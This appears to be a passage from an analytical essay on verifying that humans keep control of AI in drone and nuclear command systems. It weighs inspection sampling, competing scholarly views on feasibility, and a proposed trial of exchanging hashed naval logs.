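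Inspectors can also mistake an unaltered console for an altered one. If they do this with one unaltered console in 100, a sample of 20 unaltered consoles will produce at least one false accusation 18 per cent of the time. Undocumented repairs to old equipment could easily cause such mistakes. The two governments would need an agreed way to re-examine a suspect console before anyone announced a violation.

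Sampling works best against cheating that requires many compromised devices. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one guarantee processor in every 1,000 as it leaves the factory, which would give a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Secretly training a large model would require many compromised chips, but stealing a finished model might require only one. Automated launch is more like the theft. If one hidden console can send the order to the whole force, a state has no reason to alter more than one, and it would probably leave that console off the list that inspectors sample from, so sampling would not find it.

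### The dispute over feasibility

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin argues that verification would remain "daunting even with highly intrusive inspections". Earlier treaties limited things satellites could see, such as silos, submarines and missile tests, but AI work happens indoors, and most of it is civilian. On-site visits don't help much, because inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it, and a determined state could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". He recommends that each state concentrate on reducing the risks from its own systems.

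In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds more reason for hope in the nuclear record. He reviews treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) forces, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system that states widely adopted has had no known major failure, and it caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Violations that went undetected would not appear in this record.

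The early, weaker systems failed. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, because inspectors concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared. In response, governments greatly strengthened the rules. Baker infers that states should begin with an incomplete system for AI, with the authority to close its gaps quickly when the political will appears. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise inspected intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of the more important long-range ones.

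Much of the disagreement arises because each writer is considering a different verification task. Baker's lessons for AI concern the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips, where inspectors can visit buildings and count hardware. He does not claim that inspectors could find a small program in a command post. Lin is considering agreements to give up certain uses of AI, which require proof that something is absent. Gubrud's approach avoids part of that difficulty by requiring proof that a person acted. But Lin has the stronger argument about the second path, because a rival that wants to be sure no machine can launch also needs proof of an absence.

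His objection is much weaker against physical facts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Inspectors could look at a firebreak that is a physical gap between two machines, which only a person can bridge, but a rival cannot see one that is a few lines of code, and its owner can delete it. The Association also wants independent audits. Auditors with security clearances from their own government could read code that foreign inspectors will never see, though the rival would have to trust the auditors.

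### From drones to nuclear command

The prospects differ a great deal between weapons. The ratings below are rough judgments that assume both governments want the checks to succeed.

| What a rival wants to check | Best available evidence | What could stay hidden | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads stored apart from missiles | Satellite images, seals and counts on site | Undeclared warheads | Good |
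| A human order behind a drone attack | Matching records from console and drone | An autonomous mode saved for a major war | Fair |
| Crews and wiring at declared launch centres | Visits under managed access, random samples of hardware | A hidden transmitter or an undeclared centre | Poor to fair |
| Human review of missile warnings | Opened log entries from drills and false alarms | Tracks that the software discarded before logging began | Poor |
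| No automatic launch path anywhere | Defectors, intelligence and whistle-blowers | The path itself | Very poor |

Armies own thousands of drones and use them often, which helps inspectors by giving them many attacks to investigate and large fleets to sample. If inspectors miss one illegal attack, they may catch the next, and the missed attack will not have destroyed a country. Armies also recover each other's crashed drones and take them apart, which yields evidence that nobody agreed to hand over. Gubrud and Altmann add that a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing, which is hard to conceal.

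These advantages shrink in a major war, when they would matter most. A state fighting for its survival may refuse to open its records, and it could load new software onto its whole drone fleet overnight. A peacetime inspection of drones is therefore better evidence of a state's habits than of what it would do in such a war.

Nuclear command has almost the opposite features. There are few sites, the weapons are not used in combat, and the secrets are among the most valuable a state has. A rival gains little from catching 19 violations out of 20 if the one it misses is a machine that can start a nuclear war. Political conditions are also unfavorable. New START expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note, and China has never accepted such inspections of its nuclear weapons.

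Baker's pattern of starting small suggests a trial that would expose few secrets. During a naval exercise, two rivals could log every change of mode in their ships' automatic defences, exchange hashes of the logs every hour and afterwards disclose ten entries that the other side picked at random. The code and the sensor data would stay on board. Each navy would learn how often its log broke down, whether its officers tolerated the signing, and what a normal record looks like before it had to judge a suspicious one. The same procedure could later cover orders to move nuclear launchers, whose movements satellites can already see. Warning software would probably be the last thing either government agreed to include. Until then, each would have to rely on the other's word about human control at the warning stage, where Petrov caught the error in 1983.
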